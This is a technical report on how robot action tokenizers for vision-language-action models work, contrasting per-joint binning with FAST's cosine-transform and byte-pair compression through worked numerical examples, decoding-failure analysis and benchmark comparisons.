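# What a Single Token Means in Compressed and Learned Robot Action Tokenizers

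## What did one action token mean before compression, and why was that given up?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, built on a vision-language model, that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the class a little more loosely, as any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and rests on at least one large vision or language model. Many VLAs produce movement the way a language model produces text. The network outputs one discrete symbol after another from a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder turns the finished string into numbers for the motors. Those symbols are action tokens. (Zhong and colleagues use "action token" much more broadly, for eight kinds of output that include sentences, program code and goal images. Here it means only the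 discrete symbols that decode into motor commands.)

In the first VLAs, an action token had an exact physical meaning because it set one commanded quantity at one moment. That meaning was given up in newer tokenizers to make the token strings much shorter. This matters to anyone who hopes to explain or edit a robot's behaviour through its tokens.

### The grid and the bins

A robot arm receives a command at regular timesteps, perhaps 5 times a second on a slow setup and 50 times on a fast one. Each command has D action dimensions, such as the velocity of one joint or the opening of the gripper. For short, this report calls each dimension a "joint", even when it is a displacement of the hand. Many policies predict several timesteps at once as an action chunk, a grid of H future timesteps by D joints. According to Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, chunks span 3 to 5 timesteps on crude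 systems and 20 to 50 on dexterous, high-frequency robots.

An action tokenizer turns this grid into tokens and back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists binning as the simplest way to do this. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took binning from RT-1, an earlier robot model, and used it in *RT-2*, the work that gave VLAs their name. Their arm needed three numbers for a change of position, three for a change of rotation and one for the gripper, plus a signal to end the episode. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal intervals and recorded the interval's number, so one command became a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". (The text describes eight integers per action, but the printed example has seven.) One of their two base models already had a token for every integer up to 1000. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with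 action tokens.

*OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source model, kept the 256 bins and the overwriting trick. Its bins span the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of each joint's training values, because a few outliers would otherwise stretch the range and make every bin wider. It produces seven tokens per timestep.

RT-2 and OpenVLA predict one timestep at a time, but binning can also encode a whole chunk by concatenating the tokens from each timestep. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as T(1,1), …, T(1,D), …, T(H,1), …, T(H,D), with all joints at the first timestep, then all joints at the second, and so on. A chunk of H timesteps and D joints therefore takes H × D tokens, one for each joint at each timestep.

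To decode a token, the decoder can return the midpoint of the bin it names. If joint d has a range from −1 to 1, each of its 256 bins is about 0.0078 wide. Raising T(3,2) by one therefore makes joint 2 move 0.0078 more at timestep 3 and changes no other cell of the grid. Any string of bin tokens decodes to a valid chunk, which is why Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, call binning reliable despite its faults.

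### What an attribution to a bin token explains

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to one chosen output quantity. Computing one requires first choosing that quantity, which must be a single number F, and then scoring the inputs against it. A gradient method measures how fast F changes when a pixel or a word embedding changes slightly. A perturbation method removes or alters part of the input and measures how much F changes.

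Both kinds are currently used on robots. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studies robots that follow route instructions. Its perturbation test blurs parts of the image and deletes words or swaps them for antonyms, and its gradient test uses the average log-probability of the output tokens as F. In *STAR* (2026), the output of interest is a vector, which must first be reduced to a number. *STAR* does this by projecting the action onto its own direction, then holds that direction fixed and differentiates the result with respect to the image. F has to be chosen before any heat map is computed, and it determines which output the heat map explains.

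Under binning, the obvious choice for F is the log-probability of the token the policy chose for one cell, say T(3,2). That token alone sets joint 2 at timestep 3, so a heat map for the token is also a heat map for that joint at that timestep. Because the bins lie in order along the joint's range, one can also differentiate the expected command in physical units, by taking F to be the sum of the bin midpoints weighted by their probabilities.

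There was a catch from the start, though. These policies are autoregressive, meaning that they generate the string from left to right and condition each token on the observation o and on the prefix, the tokens already generated. The probability of a string of n tokens is a product:

p(T₁, …, Tₙ | o) = p(T₁ | o) · p(T₂ | T₁, o) · … · p(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁, o)

Suppose a cup stands to the left of the arm. The first sideways token commits the arm to moving left, and by timestep 5 the model can predict "left" from the earlier tokens. A gradient taken at timestep 5 with those tokens held fixed may then give the cup's pixels almost no weight, even though the arm would have gone elsewhere without the cup. The gradient correctly measures how the image still affects this token given the first four timesteps, but finding out why the arm is moving left requires changing the image and having the policy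 generate the whole string again.

Researchers handle this in different ways. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) holds the model's cached context fixed, computes maps for the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of one selected action, and describes them only as local sensitivity. One method in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* subtracts what the preceding tokens already explain from each token's map. Others change the policy. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes WorldVLA, a model whose attention mask stops the current action from drawing on earlier ones, so that an early mistake does not spread.

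*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much information the first tokens of an action chunk carry, using Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each chunk had 8 timesteps and 7 joints, which made 56 binned tokens. One policy was trained to predict all 56. Another was trained to predict only the first eight, which in the usual order cover the first timestep and one joint of the second, and the other 48 were looked up in the training data. The first eight tokens almost always determined the rest in that data, which contained 179,621 distinct openings and 179,622 distinct full strings. That count alone proves little, because eight numbers with 256 bins each rarely match by chance.

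The rollouts are better evidence. When the robot executed four timesteps of each chunk before predicting again, the eight-token policy succeeded in 51.0% of episodes, compared with 67.7% for the full policy. When it executed all eight timesteps, the success rates were 28.1% and 68.6%. Only 10 of the 116,977 openings that the policy produced exactly matched a training entry, so the lookup almost always used the nearest one, and the retrieved movements did more harm over a full chunk. The first timestep therefore carries a good deal of information about the next few timesteps and less about later ones.

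So the token-to-cell correspondence under binning was exact on the decoder's side only. On the model's side, each token already leaned on its neighbours.

### Why binning gave way

Binning produces long token strings, which are slow to generate. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 0.33 seconds for OpenVLA to produce one timestep on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each token requires one sequential pass through the network, so a chunk of K timesteps of D tokens each requires K × D passes and takes K times as long as a single timestep. At that rate, 50 timesteps, or one second of movement on a 50 Hz robot, would take more than 16 seconds to generate.

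A model trained on finely sampled binned tokens can fail to learn the movement at all. This is a more basic problem than slowness, which better engineering might have fixed. Pertsch and colleagues showed this failure with a toy task. They generated four random points, drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through them, and trained a small autoregressive transformer to predict the curve from the points. Each value on the curve became one of 256 bin tokens. They repeated the experiment with the same curves sampled at increasing densities, from 25 to 800 timesteps per sequence.

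At low sampling rates, the model predicted the curves well. As the rate rose, the mean squared error climbed steeply, until the model just copied the first value, producing a flat line. The curves were no harder at higher rates, so a model of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, should have done about equally well at every rate. When Pertsch and colleagues trained on tokens from a compressed version of the same curves, the error stayed low throughout.

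Their explanation starts from the training objective. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so its learning signal depends on how much new information each token adds. For a smooth signal, that amount approaches zero as the timesteps get shorter. For example, suppose a curve sweeps once across all 256 bins at constant speed. With 25 samples, neighbouring values are about ten bins apart, and the model has to predict where the curve is heading. With 800 samples, they are a third of a bin apart, so about two in three tokens are identical to the one before.

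Copying the previous token is then right most of the time. During training the model receives the true previous token at every step, so copying gives a low loss and leaves little training signal for learning anything better. At run time the model receives its own previous output instead, so a policy that copies it stands still.

The total information in a token sequence is the sum of what each token adds to the ones before it. Four points determine the whole curve, so sampling more densely hardly increases the total, even though it produces 32 times as many tokens.

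Results on robots were consistent with the toy result. On the two fastest tasks that Pertsch and colleagues tried with binning, clearing a table at 20 Hz and folding T-shirts at 50 Hz, the binned policies made no progress, whereas policies trained on compressed tokens learned both. They also trained OpenVLA on shirt folding, once with bins and once with their own tokenizer, and the version with their tokenizer did significantly better. Since the network was the same, that comparison isolates the tokenizer's effect well.

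Pertsch and colleagues also cite OpenVLA's history, but this seems to be weaker support. *OpenVLA* reports that token accuracy stayed low on DROID, a large and varied dataset recorded at 15 Hz, and suggests using a larger model or giving DROID a larger share of the training data. Pertsch and colleagues think the sampling rate contributed. But OpenVLA predicted one timestep at a time, so its prefix never contained the previous timestep's tokens and it could not copy them. DROID's variety may have been the larger obstacle.

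The case against binning therefore applies to long, finely sampled chunks predicted left to right. Chen and colleagues found that, with chunks of only 8 timesteps, binned policies did about as well as policies with learned tokenizers trained only to reconstruct actions, though the binned policies used seven times as many tokens. The model in *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) still uses bins. It gives every cell of the grid its own token and fills the cells in parallel, and each position can attend to all the others.

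For policies that do generate token by token, the saving from compression is large. Pertsch and colleagues counted the average number of tokens in one second of movement, at comparable reconstruction accuracy:

| Dataset | Joints | Timesteps per second | Binned tokens | FAST tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
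| Shirt folding (two arms) | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Binning produces one token per joint at each timestep. Compression produces about 30 tokens per arm in every dataset except the slowest, which suggests that the compressed count depends on the complexity of the movement much more than on how often the robot samples it.

For a chunk of 50 timesteps and 7 joints, binning needs 50 × 7 = 350 tokens. Physical Intelligence reports that its FAST tokenizer uses 30 to 60 tokens per chunk. A single seven-joint arm should fall near 30, since the higher figure belongs to robots with two arms. At 30 tokens, each token covers nearly twelve of the 350 values on average, so there can no longer be one token per joint per timestep.

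### What took its place

Action tokenizers use three compression techniques. The first, a frequency transform, rewrites each joint's path through the chunk as a sum of waves, with slow waves for the overall shape and fast ones for abrupt changes. It stores the strength of each wave, so every stored number affects every timestep in the chunk. The second, byte-pair merging, is also used by language models on text. It replaces frequent neighbouring symbols with one new symbol, so one token can stand for several numbers, possibly from different joints. FAST applies the first technique and then the second.

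The third technique learns the representation during training. One neural network compresses the chunk into a few entries from a finite list, and a second reconstructs the chunk from them. In *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), for instance, a learned tokenizer turns 8 timesteps into 7 tokens. In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) note that tokenizers often don't make explicit what each token contributes to the reconstructed action.

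*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) uses an old scheme with OpenVLA and a new one with a smaller model, MiniVLA. Both models output seven tokens here. Each OpenVLA token is one component of a single command, while MiniVLA's tokens are learned codes that a decoder expands together into a movement ten timesteps long.

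## How does FAST turn a movement into tokens?

FAST encodes an action chunk in five steps. It normalizes the values in each action dimension, rewrites each dimension's values over time as a weighted sum of cosines, scales and rounds the weights, arranges the resulting integers in one sequence, and merges frequent runs of integers into single tokens. The decoder reverses these steps. The running example below has H = 4 timesteps and D = 2 action dimensions, a joint and a gripper, so it is small enough to check by hand.

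### Normalization and the cosine transform

Joint angles, hand displacements and gripper openings have different units and ranges. Pertsch and colleagues therefore rescale each dimension so that the 1st percentile of its training values becomes −1 and the 99th becomes 1:

x = 2 · (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Here a is the raw command, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles. The few values beyond the percentiles fall outside the interval. In the example, the normalized joint commands rise steadily, [0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6], and the gripper commands switch suddenly halfway through, [−1, −1, 1, 1].

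The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then rewrites each dimension's H values as H weights, called coefficients, on H fixed cosine waves. Physical Intelligence points out that JPEG images and MP3 audio rely on the same transform. With timesteps t and waves k both numbered from 0 to H − 1, the coefficients are

C_k = s_k · Σ_t x_t · cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

and the inverse transform is

x_t = Σ_k s_k · C_k · cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

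where s₀ = √(1/H) and s_k = √(2/H) for every other k. The released FAST code uses these factors, which make the transform orthonormal: the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared original values. Some definitions of the DCT scale the coefficients differently. The choice matters because it determines how coarse the later rounding is.

For H = 4, the waves look like this, with the factors s_k included:

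| Wave | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (constant) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| k = 1 (slowest) | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| k = 2 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| k = 3 (fastest) | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 |

Each coefficient is the sum, over all timesteps, of the path's value times the wave's value. For the joint and the slowest wave, this gives 0 × 0.653 + 0.2 × 0.271 − 0.4 × 0.271 − 0.6 × 0.653 = −0.446. The joint's four coefficients are [0.6, −0.446, 0, −0.032], and the gripper's are [0, −1.848, 0, 0.765]. The first two waves capture almost all of the joint's steady rise, but capturing the gripper's sudden switch also takes the fastest wave.

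At this point FAST has saved nothing, since four values per dimension have become four coefficients, and it has lost nothing either.

### Scaling and rounding

FAST next multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds it to the nearest integer. The joint's scaled coefficients, [6, −4.46, 0, −0.32], round to [6, −4, 0, 0], and the gripper's, [0, −18.48, 0, 7.65], round to [0, −18, 0, 8]. Small coefficients become zero, and most coefficients are small in a smooth chunk of 20 or 50 timesteps.

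The scale sets the trade-off between accuracy and compression. With a scale of 1, the joint's coefficients would round to [1, 0, 0, 0], and the decoder would return a constant 0.5 instead of the rise. Pertsch and colleagues used a scale of 10 for all their single-dataset tokenizers and found that results were not very sensitive to this choice.

### Flattening and byte-pair encoding

To turn the table of integers into one row, FAST writes down the lowest frequency of every dimension, then the next frequency of every dimension, and so on:

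[6, 0, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8]

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) shortens this row without losing information. Its vocabulary starts with one symbol for each integer in the coefficients' range. Training counts adjacent pairs of symbols across many flattened chunks, adds a new symbol for the most frequent pair, replaces that pair everywhere, and repeats until the vocabulary has 1,024 entries. If the integers ran from −100 to 100, 201 entries would be single integers and 823 would be merges. Merges can contain earlier merges, so some entries represent long sequences of integers.

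Suppose training has produced the entries A = (6, 0), B = (−4, −18) and C = (0, 0, 0, 8), with C built from (0, 0) and (0, 8). The chunk then becomes A B C, which is three tokens instead of the eight that binning would need. B holds one joint coefficient and one gripper coefficient, so it doesn't represent the joint or the gripper alone.

For this step, the released code shifts the integers so that the smallest becomes zero, treats each one as a character in a string, and runs an ordinary text tokenizer on the string. Pertsch and colleagues note that other lossless methods, such as Huffman coding, could also work. They chose BPE because efficient implementations exist and because it produces a fixed-size vocabulary, which fits easily into a language model's.

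Policies trained directly on the rounded coefficients, without BPE, did worse at table clearing and shirt folding than policies trained with full FAST, but still better than policies trained with binning. The DCT alone already concentrates the information in a few symbols. But without BPE, the model has to generate hundreds of tokens per chunk, many of them zeros from which it learns little.

### Decoding, and where the error arises

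The decoder expands A B C back into eight integers, puts them back in the table, divides by 10 and applies the inverse DCT. The joint's first value is 0.6 × 0.500 − 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.039. The whole round trip looks like this:

| Stage | Joint | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized commands | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| DCT coefficients | 0.6, −0.446, 0, −0.032 | 0, −1.848, 0, 0.765 |
| Scaled and rounded | 6, −4, 0, 0 | 0, −18, 0, 8 |
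| Decoded commands | 0.04, 0.19, 0.41, 0.56 | −0.96, −1.01, 1.01, 0.96 |

The joint should have started at 0, but rounding moved its start to 0.039. One coefficient went from −0.446 to −0.4 and another from −0.032 to 0, which accounts for the whole error (0.046 × 0.653 + 0.032 × 0.271 = 0.039). These changes also affect the other three timesteps, because each coefficient scales a wave that spans the whole chunk.

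Rounding is the only step that loses information, except that the released code also raises any coefficient below the lowest value in the tokenizer's training data to that value, which should rarely matter. At a scale of 10, rounding changes a coefficient by at most 0.05. Because the transform is orthonormal, the root-mean-square error of a decoded path is also at most 0.05, on a range of width 2.

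The BPE vocabulary is the only learned part, and training it usually takes a few minutes. The percentiles are simple statistics computed from the data, and the cosine waves are the same for every robot.

Decoding can fail because the tokens must expand to exactly H × D integers, and next-token prediction doesn't enforce this. If the policy produced A C, the decoder would get six integers for a table of eight cells. The released code then sets every coefficient to zero. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActionCodec2* that one extra or missing token therefore causes the whole chunk to be discarded, and the robot rests in place. In their tests, they pad short sequences with zeros and cut off long ones, which improved FAST's results.

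### Why the low frequencies come first

FAST could also have listed all of the joint's coefficients before the gripper's, as [6, −4, 0, 0, 0, −18, 0, 8]. Pertsch and colleagues rejected that order because policies ran more stably when they predicted the low frequencies first. Putting low frequencies first means the policy predicts the average level and slow trend of every joint before any detail. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that early FAST tokens tend to describe coarse motion.

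The evidence that this order is necessary is fairly thin. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) compared putting low frequencies first with going joint by joint, using a tokenizer that has FAST's DCT but a different merging method. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks, success rates with all the training data were 91.3% for low frequencies first and 91.4% for joint by joint. With a sixteenth of the data, joint by joint did better, at 42.8% against 36.0%. These chunks had only 10 timesteps, so the order may still matter for the 50-timestep chunks on which Pertsch and colleagues trained some of their policies.

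### One vocabulary for many robots

A BPE vocabulary fitted to one dataset has to be refitted for the next. To avoid this, Pertsch and colleagues trained FAST+, a universal version of the tokenizer, on about a million one-second trajectories from real robots. The robots had one arm, two arms or a mobile base, and most received between 5 and 50 commands per second. Pertsch and colleagues included many datasets three times, expressing the same movements as joint commands, hand movements relative to the world, and hand movements relative to the camera. They recommend using FAST+ on one-second chunks normalized to [−1, 1].

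FAST+ used at most half as many tokens as binning on datasets outside its training mixture, including data from humanoids, dexterous hands and a self-driving car. In policy training, it closely matched tokenizers fitted to each dataset. The policy training result is a weaker test of universality because the tokenizer's training mixture included data from the real-robot evaluation tasks.

Shirai and colleagues got a much less favourable result for FAST+ on LIBERO, where it reached 85.7% and a FAST vocabulary rebuilt from DROID data reached 92.4%. With half the demonstrations, the gap grew to 59.4% against 83.8%. Fitting to the test tasks does not explain the rebuilt version's advantage, because DROID is not LIBERO data. Its smaller vocabulary, 512 entries against 2,048, may be part of the reason, since the same demonstrations contain fewer examples of each token when the vocabulary is large.

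### What Pertsch and colleagues measured

As well as comparing FAST with binning, Pertsch and colleagues compared its compression with that of finite scalar quantization (FSQ), a learned tokenizer that compresses the chunk with a neural network. On six datasets, they varied the number of tokens each method could use. FSQ was more efficient when a rough reconstruction was enough, but FAST was better when the reconstruction had to be precise.

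The policy tests compared tokenizers while keeping the network the same. Most runs used the architecture of π0, a VLA built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and all used one-second action chunks. FAST matched or outperformed FSQ, with the clearest advantage on dexterous real-robot tasks. Training with FAST also produced the first DROID policy that could operate in unfamiliar rooms without further training. The quantitative test of that policy covered 44 trials.

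Another experiment compared FAST with the original π0, which has no action tokens and generates continuous commands by refining random noise over about ten steps, a method related to image diffusion. On LIBERO and shirt folding, datasets of under 50 hours each, the two performed about equally well. On the larger table-clearing dataset, the FAST version reached high performance with a third as many training steps as the original. When trained on the full π0 mixture of about 10,000 hours, it matched the original with a fifth of the GPU hours.

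The drawback is that the FAST version runs more slowly. It took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement on a consumer graphics card, while the original took about 100. The FAST version generates every token with a 2-billion-parameter language model, whereas the original does most of its work in a 300-million-parameter module. Pertsch and colleagues saw no harm from the delay, but they tested only tasks in which the objects stay still.

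### How FAST has fared in 2026

FAST is now a standard baseline, and most comparisons with other tokenizers come from researchers presenting a new one. Three of these studies, by Shirai and colleagues, by Dong and colleagues, and by Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), held the policy network fixed and tested several tokenizers on LIBERO. The last, *ActionPiece*, trains a learned tokenizer to preserve the relative distances between movements. The tokenizers compared with FAST include BEAST, which describes movements with smooth spline curves, and two learned tokenizers, *ActionCodec* (2026) and *OAT* (2026), which orders its tokens from coarse to fine. LIBERO-Plus alters LIBERO's scenes, cameras and instructions, and SimplerEnv simulates a real tabletop setup.

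| Comparison | Benchmark | FAST | Newly proposed tokenizer | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirai and colleagues | LIBERO | 92.4% | 91.4% | 91.5% (BEAST) |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO | 92.1% | 94.8% | 93.7% (ActionCodec) |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO-Plus | 64.3% | 68.8% | 64.2% (ActionCodec) |
| Dong and colleagues | LIBERO | 92.8% | 98.2% | 96.4% (OAT) |
| Dong and colleagues | LIBERO-Plus | 69.7% | 79.5% | 73.2% (OAT) |
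| Dong and colleagues | SimplerEnv | 86.0% | 93.8% | 86.5% (BEAST) |

FAST's LIBERO scores are very similar across three different networks, but they are no longer the highest. The learned tokenizers are less consistent. In tests by Dong and colleagues, OAT beat FAST on LIBERO but scored only 19.0% on SimplerEnv, where ActionCodec scored 64.4%. The comparison by Lian and colleagues may understate FAST's performance because it used 0.4-second chunks (8 timesteps at 20 Hz) instead of the recommended one-second chunks.

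Binning did better in these tests than its record on fast robots suggests. Shirai and colleagues found that it scored 89.5% on full LIBERO. With a sixteenth of the data, it scored 37.8%, compared with 34.4% for rebuilt FAST. Their chunks took only 70 binned tokens each, so binning's main weakness hardly affected the results.

FAST has performed worse on real robots. *OAT* reports that FAST succeeded in 8 of 20 trials on one task and 6 of 20 on another, while its own tokenizer succeeded in 16 of 20 on each. It attributes FAST's results to inconsistent decoding and overly aggressive movements. Shirai and colleagues say FAST rarely produced undecodable sequences on their robot, and when it did, they discarded the sequence and queried the policy again. Dong and colleagues used their more error-tolerant decoder and still measured 50.8% task progress for FAST, compared with 73.9% for a version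 of ActionCodec2. Malformed sequences therefore probably don't fully explain FAST's weaker results.

Delay also lowers FAST's success rate. When Dong and colleagues reran LIBERO with a clock that kept running while the policy computed, the rate fell to 35.9%. The median wait for the first command was 0.9 seconds, and one wait in ten exceeded 4 seconds. Other tokenizers that decode whole chunks had success rates between 60.6% and 87.2%.

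Dong and colleagues also encoded and decoded LIBERO demonstrations, then replayed the result without a policy. FAST reproduced individual commands to within 1 millimetre, but the hand drifted by about 40 millimetres per episode. When commands are small displacements, the net movement over a chunk is their sum, which equals √H × C₀ because every other wave sums to zero. A rounding error in C₀ therefore shifts the end point, and the next chunk, which is encoded separately, does not correct it. Even so, 90% of the replayed episodes succeeded with FAST, compared with at most 80% for the other whole-chunk tokenizers. A policy that receives a new observation before each chunk can correct some of the drift.

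Shirai and colleagues identified a different weakness, in the merging step. BPE always splits a given row of integers the same way, but other splits decode to the same movement. In the running example, [A, B, C] and [A, −4, −18, C] are interchangeable. Their TOAST method replaces BPE with a probabilistic tokenizer and picks a split at random each time a demonstration comes up in training. This made no significant difference with the full LIBERO data, but it raised the success rate from 36.0% to 42.8% with a sixteenth of that data, and from 35.0% to 50.8% on four real-robot tasks.

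When tested on different splits of the same held-out movement, policies trained on a single split gave the alternatives a much higher loss. Training with random splits reduced that gap to almost nothing. The probability an ordinary FAST policy gives a token therefore depends on both the movement and how the tokenizer happens to divide the row.

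## What does a single FAST token say about time and joints?

Unlike a bin token, which sets one joint at one timestep, a FAST token is not tied to one timestep or one joint, has no fixed place in the grid, and is not the only way to encode its part of the movement. The example above shows all four differences. In it, a steadily rising joint and a gripper that switches halfway became the row [6, 0, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8], which was then split into the tokens A = (6, 0), B = (−4, −18) and C = (0, 0, 0, 8).

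### One coefficient moves the whole chunk

Suppose the −4 in B becomes −5. This integer is the joint's coefficient on the slowest wave. Dividing the change of −1 by the scale of 10 gives −0.1, so the joint's path gains −0.1 times that wave, or about [−0.07, −0.03, +0.03, +0.07]. The path goes from [0.04, 0.19, 0.41, 0.56] to [−0.03, 0.16, 0.44, 0.63]. It starts lower and ends higher, and the joint's value changes at all four timesteps.

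Longer chunks behave the same way. With 50 timesteps, increasing a joint's constant coefficient by one unit raises all 50 commands by 0.014, and a unit change in any other coefficient changes them by up to 0.02. Some waves are exactly zero at a few timesteps (k = 2 at t = 12 and t = 37), but every wave spans the whole chunk. FAST therefore lacks temporal locality, the property that changing one token affects the decoded movement only within a short span of time.

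Changing a joint's command at one time step can also change all of that joint's coefficients. Suppose the command at t = 2 had been 0.8 instead of 0.4, with the other commands unchanged. Re-encoding the chunk gives the row [8, 0, −6, −18, −2, 0, 2, 8]. All four of the joint's coefficients have changed, and none of A, B and C can appear in the new token string, so no single token in the original string encoded the command at t = 2.

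### One token can hold several joints

Because FAST lists the row frequency by frequency, the neighbouring integers that BPE merges usually belong to different joints, as they do in B. B's −4 tilts the joint's path, and its −18 makes most of the gripper's switch. Pertsch and colleagues intended this, since BPE can exploit regularities such as commands that often occur together across joints. In their shirt-folding data, a token covers about 13 integers on average, which is nearly one whole frequency for a robot with 14 action dimensions. The number probably varies widely between tokens, because long runs of zeros merge easily and large, unusual values don't.

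Merging makes small edits harder. To change the joint's −4 to −5 in one token and leave the gripper's −18 unchanged, the policy needs a vocabulary entry for exactly (−5, −18). Without one, it must output −5 and −18 as separate tokens. Under binning, the next token number up means a slightly larger command, but BPE numbers its merged entries in the order it creates them, so consecutive numbers can stand for unrelated movements of different joints.

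The released code implements FAST in *processing action tokenizer*, where the text tokenizer merges the bytes of the characters that stand for the integers. Characters numbered 128 and above take two or more bytes in the standard text encoding, so a token can begin or end partway through an integer. The example here keeps integers whole, which is simpler but makes the real tokens look slightly easier to interpret than they are.

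### A token has no fixed place in the table

A FAST token is a run of integers without an address. The decoder expands the tokens from left to right and fills the table of coefficients in order, so where a token's integers land depends on how many came before. Let n be the number of integers in all the preceding tokens. Counting everything from zero, integer j of the current token lands at

frequency k = ⌊(n + j) / D⌋, dimension d = (n + j) mod D

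where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the string A B C, two integers precede B, so with D = 2 its −4 lands at k = 1 for the joint and its −18 at k = 1 for the gripper.

If the single-integer token (6) replaces A = (6, 0), the value 6 is still right, and the lost 0 had no effect on the gripper anyway. B and C are unchanged, but only one integer now precedes B, so its −4 becomes the gripper's average level and its −18 becomes the joint's slowest wave. The whole row is [6, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8], which has seven integers where the table needs eight. If the decoder adds a zero at the end, the joint receives the coefficients [6, −18, 0, 8] and the gripper [−4, 0, 0, 0]. The decoded joint commands are [−0.66, −0.71, 1.31, 1.26], and the gripper stays at −0.20 throughout. The gripper's sudden switch now appears in the joint's movement, added to the joint's own average, and the last two joint commands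 fall outside the normal range of −1 to 1.

Replacing a token with one that has the same number of integers causes no such shift. A shift of exactly D integers keeps every value with its joint but moves it to a different frequency. For example, if the policy left out A, B would set the average levels of both the joint and the gripper.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Action Decoding Errors*, the user kiddyna posted a 12-token output from a policy trained on part of LIBERO. Token 271 followed by token 326 appears at the start of the output and again at the fifth and sixth positions. The first 271 begins at the constant coefficient of the first action dimension, but the second must begin at a different coefficient because four tokens precede it.

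The string doesn't specify the shape of the table. According to the repository page by Pertsch and colleagues, the decoder needs the number of timesteps and action dimensions, which are either supplied by the user or saved from an earlier call. If these were set to two timesteps and four action dimensions, the decoder would still accept A B C but return a different movement.

### Several token strings can give one movement

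BPE keeps the smaller pieces it merged to build each entry. A and B can therefore each be written as one token or as two single integers. C was built from (0, 0) and (0, 8), so it can be written in six ways, from the single token down to 0, 0, 0, 8. This gives 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 token strings for the same eight integers and the same movement.

The encoder only ever produces one of the 24, but the policy can generate any of them. The probability of the movement is therefore a sum:

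p(movement | o) = Σ p(string | o), over all strings that expand to its coefficients

The probability of A B C is only a lower bound on the probability of the movement. If a policy gave A B C a probability of 0.6 and the version with B split in two a probability of 0.1, the movement would have a probability of at least 0.7.

How far the sum exceeds its largest term depends on the training. Ordinary FAST policies are trained only on the encoder's split, and the high losses that Shirai and colleagues measured on alternative splits suggest that the other strings get little probability. Training with random splits, as in TOAST, deliberately spreads probability across the strings, so one string can be far less probable than the movement it encodes.

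### When the integers don't fill the table

BPE guarantees that the decoder can recover any row the encoder has compressed, but not that an arbitrary string of tokens expands to the H × D integers that fill the table. *OAT* therefore calls FAST's decoder a partial function, meaning that it has no defined output for some inputs. It lacks total decodability, the property that every possible token sequence decodes to a valid action chunk. A binned string can also have the wrong length. Stopping after H × D tokens prevents this because each bin token fills exactly one cell, but no fixed number of tokens guarantees the right length for FAST.

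How often these decoding errors occur seems to depend on the policy and its training. The output kiddyna posted had 33 integers instead of the 35 needed for 5 timesteps and 7 dimensions, and such errors still occurred occasionally after 40,000 training steps. Physical Intelligence replied that models usually learn to produce the right length within a few thousand steps, and that occasional failures are normal. Another user reported three or four errors, and sometimes more than ten, in episodes of 500 timesteps. If that robot executed all 5 timesteps of each chunk, from 3% to more than 10% of its predictions failed. Physical Intelligence considered this a bit high and suspected narrow training data or a changed environment, since decoding errors are usually a sign of an unfamiliar situation.

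Implementations handle invalid strings differently. The version of *processing action tokenizer* with a strict length check falls back on all-zero coefficients, which decode to a normalized command of zero for every joint at every timestep. Physical Intelligence's policy code, as copied in *pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py*, returns zeros without calling the FAST decoder if the policy's output lacks the text marker expected before the actions.

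A normalized zero in FAST stands for (q₁ + q₉₉) / 2, the midpoint between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training commands, so it doesn't always mean standing still. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a default action computed from dataset statistics, which fits this. If the commands are small displacements in both directions, the midpoint is close to no movement, and Physical Intelligence says the robot usually moves only a tiny bit. If they are absolute joint positions, the midpoint is a particular pose, and the robot may have to move to reach it.

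The more lenient response is to pad or cut the row to the right length. *Support for PI0+FAST (#921)*, a code change that added a FAST policy to the open-source robotics library LeRobot, does this by default. *ActionCodec* does it too, and reports that it makes FAST more usable early in training and leaves valid outputs unchanged. Dong and colleagues argue that this is justified because the coefficients fade towards zero at high frequencies, so changes at the end of the row hardly matter.

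That argument assumes the miscount occurred near the end. Here is what the lenient decoder does with two incomplete strings:

| Token string | Integers before padding | Joint | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 8 | 0.04, 0.19, 0.41, 0.56 | −0.96, −1.01, 1.01, 0.96 |
| A B | 4 | 0.04, 0.19, 0.41, 0.56 | −1.18, −0.49, 0.49, 1.18 |
| (6) B C | 7 | −0.66, −0.71, 1.31, 1.26 | −0.20, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |

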